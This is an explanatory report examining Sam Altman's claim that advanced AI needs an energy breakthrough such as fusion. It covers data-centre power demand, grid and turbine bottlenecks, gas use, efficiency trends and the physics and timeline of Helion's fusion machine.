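# Sam Altman's claim that advanced AI requires an energy breakthrough such as fusion

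## What Altman said about AI and energy

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. AI systems like ChatGPT run in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips that draw electricity day and night. In January 2024 Altman said that future AI would need far more power than people expected, and that the world could not supply it without an energy breakthrough. He meant a new or radically cheaper source of power at massive scale, such as fusion or much cheaper solar with storage. Altman has also long invested in nuclear companies, including Helion, which works on fusion, and Oklo, which works on fission.

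### The remark at Davos

Altman made the remark on 16 January 2024 at Bloomberg House, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. Brad Stone of Bloomberg interviewed him and Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, and Bloomberg released the recording as *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anna Makanju Talk AI Expansion, US Politics*. They also discussed elections, military work and publishers' data.

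Altman's widely repeated line, "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough," appears in Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* (2024). He added, "It motivates us to go invest more in fusion." Fortune (2024) printed a fuller version, in which fusion is one of several options, along with "radically cheaper" solar power with storage, "or something at massive scale". According to Reuters, Altman also said he wished the world would embrace fission.

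In Altman's sentence, "there" most plausibly means a supply of power big enough for future AI, since the conversation at that point was about electricity. Ben's Bites' *Key statements from OpenAI at WEF Davos* paraphrases him as saying that meeting the energy requirements of AI will take a breakthrough, which will also help with climate change. In August 2026 TechRadar ran the sentence as a quotation of the day and billed it as a reality check on the path to superintelligent AI, which makes it easy to read as a claim that AI research itself is waiting for a discovery.

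Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says We Still Don’t Know How Much Energy AI Will Need* (2024) reports that nobody, including Altman, knew how much energy AI would need. His Davos remark therefore rules out existing energy sources for meeting a demand whose size he did not claim to know. In the Bloomberg Law report, he accepts that AI "is going to need a lot more energy" and expects the demand to force investment in technologies that can deliver it, "none of which are the ones that are burning carbon". His exclusion of carbon-burning technologies is hard to reconcile with what he said later.

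### Power, energy and computing

Power is the rate at which a machine uses or supplies energy, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Energy is the total used over a period and can be measured in watt-hours (Wh). A 10-watt bulb that burns for five hours uses 50 watt-hours. Data centres are described by their power, in megawatts or gigawatts, because the grid has to meet their demand at every moment. The energy used for a single chatbot answer is measured in watt-hours or fractions of one. Altman pairs solar with storage because the chips also need power at night, when panels produce none.

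Fission releases energy by splitting heavy atoms, as all of today's nuclear power plants do. Advanced fission covers new reactor designs, often small and factory-built. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, and no fusion plant has yet sold electricity. Of Altman's examples at Davos, fusion would be a new energy source, while much cheaper solar would be an improvement to an existing one.

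Altman explained how AI uses computing at an infrastructure summit in Washington around March 2026, according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. Developers first train a model by running data through an enormous number of chips for weeks or months, which produces what is in effect a file of numbers. That file is then used to answer users' questions, a step the industry calls inference. Altman likened training to the 22 years a person spends growing up and getting an education, and inference to the second an adult needs to answer a physics question. Each answer takes little computing compared with the huge single effort of training, but the answers add up when hundreds of millions of people ask questions.

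Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power to train and run it. Altman told the same audience that the relation between a model's resources and its intelligence was regular enough to look like a scientific principle. If that relation holds and developers keep scaling, electricity demand will rise unless computing efficiency improves at least as fast as computing use grows.

### Cheap energy as an older cause

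Altman was calling for an energy breakthrough well before he linked it to AI. In 2015, when he ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, he wrote on his blog that "radically better energy generation" was probably the technology that would help the most people. He argued that quality of life has historically risen as the cost of energy has fallen. He was confident that the 22nd century would run on atomic energy, in which he included solar power because the sun runs on fusion, but he was unsure what would power most of the 21st. Since only one source can be the cheapest, he expected either solar (in which he counted wind and biofuels) or earthbound nuclear power to take about 80 percent of the market. He thought too few people were working on nuclear power, and announced in the same post that he would chair Helion and UPower (now Oklo).

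The post does not mention AI. Altman later described AI and energy, in a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, as "two independent interests that really converged". Before his Davos remark, he already believed the world needed fusion or very cheap solar, for reasons unrelated to data centres. This is relevant to assessing the remark, though it does not make it wrong.

By May 2023, Altman was linking AI to energy. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), he said that to build the most capable superintelligent system possible, "you need high amounts of energy". He also thought that AI might bring fusion a little sooner by speeding up materials science. He expected the costs of intelligence and energy, which he called the two most important inputs in the economy, to fall dramatically together. He sounded hopeful and did not suggest that AI would stall if the energy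 did not arrive.

His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" is darker on this point, though it concerns access to AI rather than a physical limit. In a passage that Siegler reproduces, Altman wrote that the road to that age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". To put AI into many hands, he wrote, the cost of compute (computing power) has to come down and its supply has to grow, "which requires lots of energy and chips". Without enough infrastructure, according to the lines quoted in Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), AI becomes a scarce resource that countries fight wars over and "mostly a tool for rich people". In this passage, written eight months after Davos, Altman does not specify where the energy should come from and mentions neither fusion nor solar.

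*The Gentle Singularity*, Altman's essay of June 2025, predicts that intelligence and energy will both become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, after limiting human progress for a long time. It also explains why AI should become cheaper. Once robots and automated factories can build data centres, "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". The reasoning is that the cost of an AI answer includes a share of the chips and buildings plus the electricity to run them. Automation reduces the cost of the chips and buildings, but the electricity must still be paid for. The essay doesn't explain how energy will become abundant or which kinds of power plant will supply it.

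### Gas now, fusion and solar later

During 2025, Altman spoke more boldly about how much power AI would use. At an event held by the chip maker AMD in June, he suggested that AI computing could one day need a "significant fraction" of the Earth's power, according to a secondhand account in Picciano's *Sam Altman*. In a September essay excerpted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman* (2025), he set the goal of a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. That autumn, two interviewers asked him where the power would come from.

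In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (17 October 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman why the industry did not make more of the chips that AI runs on. "Because we need to make more electrons," Altman replied, meaning electricity. He named natural gas as the short-term source and expected fusion and solar to dominate in the long run, in a ratio he could not predict.

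He told the investors at a16z much the same that autumn, with two differences. He limited his forecast about gas to the United States, where he expected it to provide most of the new supply, or at least most of the new round-the-clock supply. He also expected solar with storage and nuclear power, including small fission reactors as well as fusion, to win out in the long term. His other answer, given within weeks of this one, left out fission, but that probably means little because he was speaking off the cuff both times.

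In both conversations, Altman expected acceptance to depend largely on price. Cowen wondered whether the public would reject fusion because of the word "nuclear". Altman thought that fusion might, unfortunately, struggle at the same price as natural gas, but that adoption would be very fast at a tenth of the price. He told a16z that a crushing cost advantage would push regulators to move quickly, while nuclear power at ordinary prices would lose to public hostility for a long time. On this account, a working fusion plant would be an energy breakthrough only if its power were also cheap.

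In 2026, Altman named a wider range of energy sources. At the India AI Impact Summit in February, Fortune (2026) reported, he called concern about AI's electricity use "fair" and said the world had to move towards nuclear, wind or solar "very quickly". The reported answer did not mention gas, but he included it again around a month later at the summit in Washington, alongside solar, fission and fusion. There, according to Rev, he said he had "no doubt" that people would work out how to build huge amounts of generation.

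That confidence was about the long term. In the nearer term, he was "hoping for a miracle" in efficiency, with models that do far more per watt, to allow time to build power plants. By his figures, the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem fell about a thousandfold in the roughly 16 months between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and GPT-5.4, which gave him some grounds for hope. Energy use may not have fallen as much as cost, but such a large drop in cost would be hard to achieve without big savings in computing.

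In the spring of 2026, Altman predicted the first profitable fusion reactor within five years, according to the published summary of *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), a talk with the head of the payments company Stripe. OpenAI had by then signed 20-year agreements for power and land, according to the same summary. On 2 November 2026, he still named energy as one of the challenges facing AI, according to a one-line report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (Eastmoney, 2026).

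Altman's long-term view has hardly changed since 2015. He expects some mix of solar and nuclear to win, with the cheapest source taking most of the market. His near-term view has changed, or at least become more specific. At Davos he expected AI's demand to push money into carbon-free technologies, but less than two years later his short-term answer was gas, a fossil fuel. The two statements are consistent if the Davos remark concerned only AI in the more distant future, but the published quotations don't specify a timeframe, and many people will have understood "no way to get there" as a statement about the next few years. His later answers on energy no longer include the claim that AI cannot proceed without a breakthrough. He told Cowen that electricity was the constraint and that gas would ease it, which is a much weaker claim.

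### Capacity, cost and climate

Altman has never said exactly what would go wrong without an energy breakthrough, and his words can support any of three claims. The labels for these claims are not his. The claims need separating because evidence against one may not weaken the others.

The **capacity claim** is that existing energy sources cannot physically supply enough power, soon enough, for advanced AI. This is the plainest reading of "no way to get there", and it fits the talk of a "significant fraction" of the Earth's power and of a shortage of electrons. Two of Altman's other statements suggest that this is not his full view. He has since said he has no doubt that a portfolio including gas, solar and fission can grow to the size required, given time. The bottlenecks he described to the audience in Washington included turbines, transformers, memory-chip factories and, behind all of them,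 a shortage of skilled tradespeople. A fusion plant would need many of the same workers and much of the same electrical equipment, so a new energy source would not by itself remove those bottlenecks.

Under the milder **cost claim**, AI can grow on existing energy sources but stays scarce and expensive unless energy becomes much cheaper. This claim has the most support in Altman's writing, including his warning that AI could become a tool for rich people and his forecast that the price of intelligence will fall towards the price of electricity. It also best explains why his list at Davos included "radically cheaper" solar. Solar power already works, so making it cheaper counts as a breakthrough only if price is the obstacle.

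Altman's view of demand also supports this reading. When Cowen suggested that superintelligence might need little computing, Altman answered that people will always want more compute if it is cheaper, just as they do with energy. In the conversation with Collison he called demand for intelligence at a low enough price "effectively uncapped". If so, the amount of power AI needs depends on the price and grows as the price falls. A defender of the capacity claim could answer that price and physical supply are hard to separate in practice, since a source that is expensive and slow to build will not reach massive scale. That is fair, but it makes the obstacle one of money and time rather than impossibility.

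The **climate claim** is that AI can grow on existing energy sources, but only with unacceptable emissions. The evidence that Altman holds this view is thinner. He did say at Davos that the technologies able to deliver the energy were not the ones burning carbon, and he presented the breakthrough as a step on climate change. In India he urged a quick move to nuclear, wind or solar. But he has not said that AI should wait for clean power, and his short-term answer of natural gas suggests that he would rather build with emissions than not build. The climate claim fits him well enough as a hope about where AI's demand for power will lead, but he does not treat it as a condition on AI's growth.

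## Whether growing AI needs a new source of energy

All three claims assume that scaling will keep raising AI's demand for electricity.

### From chips to gigawatts

Training a leading model takes around 100 septillion calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI (Ostrovsky, 2026). To finish in a reasonable time, developers spread the work over hundreds of thousands of chips, each performing trillions of calculations a second. The chips use less than half of an AI data centre's power, and much of the rest goes on cooling. To train a larger model or serve more people, a developer needs more chips and more power for both the chips and the equipment around them.

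OpenAI therefore states its plans in gigawatts. In September 2025 the chip designer Nvidia announced a deal with OpenAI for at least 10 GW of computing, as reported in Natural 20's *So Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI just went*. OpenAI's main building project, Stargate, is a $500 billion venture with the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that Stargate's seven US sites will exceed 9 GW by 2029, comparable to New York City's peak demand. Gigawatts are only a rough measure of computing, because newer chips do more with the same power. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt at the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, due for completion in 2028, will support about two and a half times as much computing as a gigawatt at the older site in nearby Abilene.

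Altman's most ambitious target is a factory that could produce a gigawatt of computing capacity every week, which he proposed in the essay "Abundant Intelligence" (September 2025). He suggested, in a passage quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World, that with 10 GW of computing AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth, and that too little computing would force a choice between them. He expected the factory to take years and to need innovation "from chips to power to building to robotics".

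Such a factory would produce 52 GW of infrastructure in a year. The United States generates electricity at an average rate of roughly 500 GW, so each year's new data centres, running at full capacity, would need about a tenth of what the country now generates. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, expects total US electricity demand to rise by an average of only 2 percent a year from 2026 to 2030, with data centres responsible for about half of the increase, according to Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026). Two percent of current US generation is about 10 GW, a fifth of what a year's output from Altman's factory would require.

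China already builds power plants at roughly the required pace. It added over 400 GW to its grid in 2024, against several dozen gigawatts in the United States, according to Anthropic, a rival AI developer that was arguing for faster American permits. Much of the Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which produce well below their rated maximum on average, but the additions could probably still run 52 GW of data centres, a year's growth at a gigawatt a week. Fortune (2025) reported that Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people there considered energy a "solved problem". China added this capacity with existing technologies, so a gigawatt a week looks physically possible without an energy breakthrough, at least for some years. The United States would, however, have to build far faster than it has in recent decades.

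### What powers the largest sites now

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI had the second largest, Colossus 2, at 946 MW, and OpenAI's Abilene site was third at 824 MW. These figures cover the computing hardware but not its cooling, and Epoch expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The largest site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

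Epoch's April 2026 survey of Stargate lists the following power supplies. The capacities are for whole sites, including cooling.

| Stargate site | Planned capacity (GW) | Electricity supply |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | On-site gas and the grid, including local wind |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Mostly new generation and storage, type unknown |
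| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Grid, with 70 percent from solar, wind and batteries |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Grid, with a battery system |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | Probably the grid |

The two largest sites will run on gas alone. None of the seven depends on fusion.

AI has advanced a great deal since Altman spoke at Davos. OpenAI's best public model was then a version of GPT-4, which people used mainly to answer questions and draft text. By July 2026 OpenAI was selling agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, and its models had more than a billion active users, as its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). Developers made these advances using existing energy sources. If "no way to get there" was a forecast about the AI of the following two or three years, it was wrong. The capacity claim can now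 be true only of much larger systems, and whether those systems need a new energy source depends on how large they become.

### How much more power AI may need

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), the IEA expects data centres of all kinds to use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh, a trillion watt-hours each) in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. That is an average of about 108 GW over the year, or around 3 percent of the world's electricity demand. Ostrovsky gives a much higher estimate, writing that AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if recent trends continue.

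Part of the gap exists because the IEA counts average use, while a data centre's capacity is the most it can draw. The larger part is probably due to different methods. Ostrovsky extends a trend of doubling roughly every year, whereas the IEA judges that shortages of chips, equipment and grid connections make the more aggressive scenarios unlikely before 2030. The IEA also says demand could be higher after that, once investment has eased the shortages. Trend forecasts have changed quickly too. In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, put US AI capacity at about 5 GW and expected more than 50 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems.

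Even 100 GW would be less than the 120 GW that US industry used on average in 2025. Ostrovsky thinks the country will "probably" keep up. He points out that neither American generation nor demand has grown for decades, so the lack of growth is little evidence of how much capacity power companies could build if customers wanted it. Energy also costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually outbid others for power or pay for its own plant. xAI used gas turbines to get a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days. Four of Ostrovsky's colleagues at Epoch reached a similar conclusion in a December 2025 newsletter subtitled "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think".

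Supplying power to a single training run could be harder than supplying the national total. The largest runs in 2030 will likely draw between 4 and 16 GW, according to a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI and EPRI, while the largest US power plant has a capacity of around 7 GW. But a run does not have to take place at one site. Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch have sketched a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, each of which could use local power. They expect developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before spreading runs out this way.

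### Grid queues and turbine shortages

Many analysts nevertheless describe power as the main limit on AI in the United States. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats electricity as the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. The best evidence for this view is that data centres take longer to connect to the grid than to build. A developer can build one in 12 to 24 months, but connecting it takes 36 to 84, according to the Dutch bank Rabobank. A finished building full of expensive chips could therefore wait years for electricity.

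Developers have responded by planning their own plants. Rabobank counts over 130 GW of proposed on-site supply for US data centres, more than 80 percent of it gas. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, can be ready in about 90 days, but large gas turbines take three to seven years. Turbine orders rose by 70 percent in 2025, according to the IEA, which doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster for data centres at scale. A site without a grid connection also needs spare machines to handle breakdowns and sudden swings in load. The IEA calculates that developers therefore have to build 30 to 70 percent more generation than the site demands. Only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects that the IEA tracks by satellite had started clearing land or building.

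The delays have already cost money. Stonepeak's *The Grid Can’t Wait and Neither Can America* reports that Microsoft has disclosed an $80 billion backlog of cloud orders it cannot fill for lack of power. Stonepeak invests in infrastructure and gains if others share its alarm, but the backlog was disclosed by Microsoft itself. Electricity prices also show signs of strain. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and that an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers blame the regional grid operator's flawed forecasts instead.

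The length of the grid queue exaggerates the shortage. Developers often file several requests for one project to see which succeeds first, and speculators file requests hoping to sell their place. McKinsey's *Powering AI* finds that pending requests amount to nine times the demand it expects by 2030 in its main scenario. The bottlenecks are also local. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) explains that national generation remains sufficient even where a region runs short, and Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) similarly argues that America has the electricity but struggles to get it to the data centres.

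Slow grid connections and scarce turbines can hold AI back for years, so Altman is right to worry about power. But a fusion plant that supplied data centres through the grid would have to wait in the same queue for a connection, and one built beside a data centre would have to be ready sooner than gas or batteries. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* that fission, fusion and advanced geothermal power all carry serious engineering and financial risks that deregulation would barely reduce. He thinks changing how data centres use the existing grid would help sooner.

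### Flexible demand and solar with batteries

Ball proposes demand response, in which large customers cut their use when the grid is under strain. Power companies build enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. If new data centres drew less during those hours, existing plants and lines could serve them. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that cutting the data centres' annual consumption by 0.25 percent in this way would free 76 GW. That equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, which is small compared with the wait of several years it would avoid.

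The 76 GW estimate is a theoretical ceiling. As Ostrovsky observes, data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Some AI work can wait until electricity demand is low, but *Dodging the Firm Fixation for Data Centers and the Grid* cautions that flexibility varies between types of facility and even between users on one campus. Spare capacity elsewhere in the country also does not help a data centre whose local power line is full. Still, a third of the estimate would provide about 25 GW without any new power plants.

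Solar power with batteries could also bypass the grid queue, and it resembles one of the options Altman named at Davos. In a sunny part of the United States, panels produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so supplying a steady 1 GW from solar alone would take roughly 4 GW of panels and enough batteries to cover about 16 hours of darkness and weak light. A few cloudy days would exhaust those batteries, so many designs keep gas generators as a backup. Ostrovsky considers current batteries' short discharge time the main limitation. But developers can start with a partial system, and they are already buying batteries for other reasons. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, partly because an AI site's load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second.

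A solar site of this kind needs land, capital and some backup fuel, but no scientific discovery. If Altman counts ordinary progress in panels and batteries as the breakthrough, his prediction is much more likely to be right, but also much less surprising.

### Efficiency and the growth of use

AI might also need less power than the forecasts suggest because it is becoming more efficient. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, about as much as an oven uses in a little over a second, but he didn't explain how he got that figure. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

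If ChatGPT answers 2.5 billion queries a day, or 2.5 for each of its roughly one billion weekly users, and each query uses 0.34 Wh, the total is 850 megawatt-hours a day, an average of about 35 MW. Ostrovsky's figure gives an average of about 63 MW. By either estimate, a small part of the Abilene site could answer all of these queries.

OpenAI is building gigawatts of capacity because this calculation leaves out most of what uses the power. It excludes training new models, and developers use many times as much computing for experiments and abandoned models as for the final training run. It also treats every query as an ordinary chat. Video generation, long reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer, according to the IEA. If one query in a hundred were a task that used a thousand times as much, average power demand would rise from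 35 MW to about 390 MW.

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025. William Stanley Jevons described this pattern in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal because people would find more uses for cheaper steam power. Friar describes the same mechanism as OpenAI's business plan. In July 2026 the company cut the price of one model by 80 percent, and she wrote that when useful intelligence becomes cheaper, "more work becomes worth doing". People send roughly 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up.

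Greater efficiency increases total power use only when demand grows faster than the savings. Demand for AI has done so every year so far, though it could slow if customers found fewer profitable uses or investors lost patience. Efficiency therefore offers little reason to expect AI's power use to fall, but it does let AI keep improving during a power shortage. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling* treats AI capability as the product of available power and the efficiency with which the whole system uses it. By that formula, a developer with a fixed supply of electricity can still make progress, but more slowly.

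### Will AI cost as much as its electricity?

The cost claim depends on Altman's forecast that AI will cost little more than its electricity once machines build the data centres. The industry is still far from that point. Electricity now makes up 10 to 15 percent of the total cost of owning a data centre, according to Rabobank.

A rough calculation gives a similar result. Epoch AI (2026) puts the cost of Colossus 2 at full size at $58.0 billion for 1,531 MW of computing hardware, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. If the equipment lasts five years, that is $7.6 billion a year. Running a gigawatt of hardware constantly, with its cooling, takes about 12 million megawatt-hours a year. At Rabobank's prices, which range from $90 per megawatt-hour for grid power to $165 for on-site power, that electricity costs between $1.1 billion and $2 billion. Electricity is then 13 to 21 percent of the total,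 so a breakthrough that made it free would make AI at most about a fifth cheaper.

Automation would make electricity a larger share of the total cost. If the cost of chips and buildings fell tenfold, electricity at today's grid price would make up about 60 percent of the new total, and cheaper energy would matter a great deal. But automation alone would not cut costs that far, because much of what developers pay for chips is Nvidia's profit, which would shrink only if competition from other chip makers forced prices down.

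If AI ever costs little more than its electricity, it probably wouldn't be scarce, even without an energy breakthrough. At $95 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for a 0.34 Wh query costs about three thousandths of a cent, and a task that used a thousand times more would cost about three cents. Ordinary people could afford today's kinds of use at those prices. Altman's fear of AI as "mostly a tool for rich people" would then apply only to far heavier use, such as agents that work for each person around the clock. He expects that kind of demand, and his cost claim is reasonable for that future. But it is mistaken about what makes AI expensive in 2026, because the main expense is chips.

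### Burning gas in the meantime

Data centres cause less than 1 percent of global carbon dioxide emissions, according to IEA figures cited by Ostrovsky, and AI accounts for only part of that. The IEA expects their emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2 percent of the electricity sector's total. These shares are modest, but they are growing while governments want emissions to fall. Some of the harm is also local. According to a University of Tennessee analysis that Ostrovsky cites, nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's first Colossus data centre after the company installed gas turbines.

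One objection to Altman's position is that hoping for fusion makes it easier to excuse burning gas now. A company that expects abundant clean power in the 2030s can present each gas plant as temporary, but if the clean power arrives late, the plant keeps running. Gas turbines often last for decades, so the owner would have little financial reason to retire one early unless the replacement were very cheap.

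Altman's defenders can reply that developers choose gas because it is quick to install and would do so even if nobody had mentioned fusion. The evidence mostly supports them. Latitude Media reports that companies pick gas generators and fuel cells mainly because they are available now, and that some western projects intend to add solar, batteries and small fission reactors later. Even without on-site plants, fossil fuels would supply much of the extra power at first. Rhodium Group, a research firm, modelled higher demand from data centres and found that existing gas and coal plants would meet 55 to 85 percent of the increase through 2030 by running for more hours, because companies can add little new capacity so soon. In its model, solar and wind provide most of the new capacity by 2035 if conditions favour clean power.

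That reply explains the gas plants of the next few years better than those planned to run into the 2040s. Stargate's site in Wisconsin, with 70 percent of its power from solar, wind and batteries, suggests that OpenAI has cleaner choices in at least some places without waiting for fusion. Since existing clean sources could supply much of the power, the climate claim is a weak argument that AI needs a new energy source, though it works better as a criticism of developers who choose gas where they could have built something else.

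## Whether Helion and Oklo can deliver in time

AI can probably grow for some years on existing energy sources, but a cheaper or cleaner source would help if it arrived soon enough. Altman has backed two companies that hope to supply one. Helion is building a fusion plant in Washington state to sell electricity to Microsoft, and Oklo plans small fission reactors in Idaho and Ohio. Engineers have run reactors like Oklo's for decades, so its main problems are licensing, fuel and cost. Helion's problem is more basic, because some physicists doubt that its machine can ever produce more electricity than it uses.

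### How Helion's machine works

Fusion requires fuel at more than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have broken up into electrons and positively charged ions. Most designs for fusion power plants use the plasma's heat to boil water and drive a steam turbine. Helion's machine works in short pulses and has no turbine. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* and Helion's *Frequently asked questions* describe these steps:

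1. Magnetic pulses turn gas at each end of the machine into a ring of plasma, rather like a smoke ring. Currents inside the ring create a magnetic field that helps hold it together. Physicists call this a field-reversed configuration, or FRC.
2. Magnets fire the two rings towards each other at up to 1.6 million kilometres an hour. The rings collide and merge in a central chamber, and the collision turns their motion into heat.
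3. Coils around the chamber strengthen the magnetic field, which squeezes the plasma until it is hot and dense enough for fusion.
4. Fusion heats the plasma further and it expands. As it pushes back against the magnetic field, it drives a current in the coils, which recharges the capacitors that powered the pulse.

The last step resembles regenerative braking in an electric car, as Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, explains in *How to make fusion electricity without ignition*. The whole pulse takes less than a millisecond.

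Helion eventually wants to fuse deuterium, a form of hydrogen found in water, with helium-3, a rare form of helium. This reaction releases most of its energy in charged particles, which can push on a magnetic field. The easier fuel, deuterium with tritium (another form of hydrogen), releases most of its energy in neutrons, which have no charge and fly straight out. Helion plans to make its own helium-3 by fusing deuterium, which produces some helium-3 directly and some tritium that decays into it. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so only about 5 percent of a stock turns into helium-3 in a year. Early plants would therefore depend mostly on helium-3 made directly.

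### Why recovery efficiency matters

Many fusion researchers aim for ignition, the point at which fusion keeps the plasma hot without outside heating. Kirtley argues that Helion doesn't need it. If the machine gets back nearly all the electricity it puts into a pulse, fusion only has to make up the small remainder.

In a simplified account, the machine puts energy E into a pulse, fusion adds energy F, and the coils recover a fraction r of both. The machine breaks even when r(E + F) = E, or F = E(1 − r)/r. The capacitors of Polaris, Helion's latest prototype, can deliver 50 megajoules per pulse. To break even at 95 percent recovery, fusion would have to add about 2.6 megajoules. It would have to add 8.8 megajoules at 85 percent recovery and 75 at 40 percent, which is roughly the share of heat that a steam turbine converts to electricity.

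A real machine would recover different kinds of energy at different rates. According to Scientific American, Helion claims it can recover electricity at over 95 percent efficiency, and its models show more than 85 percent of the plasma's energy becoming useful electricity. If the first figure applied to the input energy and the second to the fusion energy, breaking even would take about 2.9 megajoules of fusion. The formula also leaves out the energy that neutrons carry away and the electricity that pumps, cooling and fuel processing consume. To sell power, a plant would also need a surplus. A 50 MW plant firing ten 50-megajoule pulses a second would need a surplus of 5 megajoules per pulse, which at 95 percent recovery takes about 7.9 megajoules of fusion.

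Helion could plausibly recover most of the input energy because, as it explains, up to 90 percent ends up in magnetic fields, from which it can flow back to the capacitors with some loss to electrical resistance. But the plasma may then hold only a small share of the energy. If it held 5 of the 50 megajoules, fusion would have to release about half the plasma's energy at 95 percent recovery and nearly twice the plasma's energy at 85 percent. If Helion has overestimated its efficiency by those ten points, it would need more than three times as much fusion energy.

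Helion says it has measured efficient recovery of magnetic energy on its prototypes. Recovering energy from a plasma that is producing fusion is harder to show, and *Direct Energy Conversion for Fusion*, an online analysis of the available methods, finds no published demonstration of it.

### Polaris and the missing net electricity

In 2021 Helion announced that Polaris would demonstrate net electricity, possibly as soon as 2024. Polaris had not done so by September 2026, when Neuhauser's *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* reported that the company had changed the goal to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". The new goal is much easier, because Polaris could meet it by turning a little fusion energy into electricity while consuming far more than it produced.

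Helion says "net electricity" caused confusion because some fusion companies count only the energy entering and leaving the plasma, while others include the whole plant. The term is ambiguous, but Helion could have stated what it would count. Its decision to drop the target instead suggests that it no longer expects Polaris to break even.

In February 2026 Helion announced that Polaris had reached 150 million degrees and produced measurable deuterium-tritium fusion, both firsts for a privately developed machine, according to CleanTech Alliance's *Helion Achieves New Industry-First Fusion Energy Milestones, Accelerating Path to Commercial Fusion* (2026). The previous prototype, Trenta, reached about 100 million degrees. Jean Paul Allain, who leads fusion research at the US Department of Energy, saw the test data and said in Helion's press release that they indicated "strong progress".

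For fusion, the plasma must be dense enough and last long enough as well as be hot enough, and Helion says deuterium with helium-3 needs 200 to 600 million degrees. In May 2026 the company still listed demonstrating electricity from fusion among its main remaining risks. To demonstrate it, Helion has to compare the energy in the capacitors before and after a pulse and show that some of the recovered energy came from fusion.

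### Orion and the Microsoft deadline

Helion began building its first power plant, Orion, in Malaga, Washington, before Polaris had passed that test. Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy 50 MW from the plant, in what Helion called the first power purchase agreement for fusion. The contract includes financial penalties if Helion fails to deliver.

Regulation and money both seem unlikely to cause the main delay. US regulators treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than fission reactors, and Washington state's health department has granted Orion licences for radioactive materials and radioactive air emissions (Łysoń, *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę*, June 2026). *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that the company's latest round had grown to that amount by mid-September, but also describes uncertainty about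 the Microsoft timetable.

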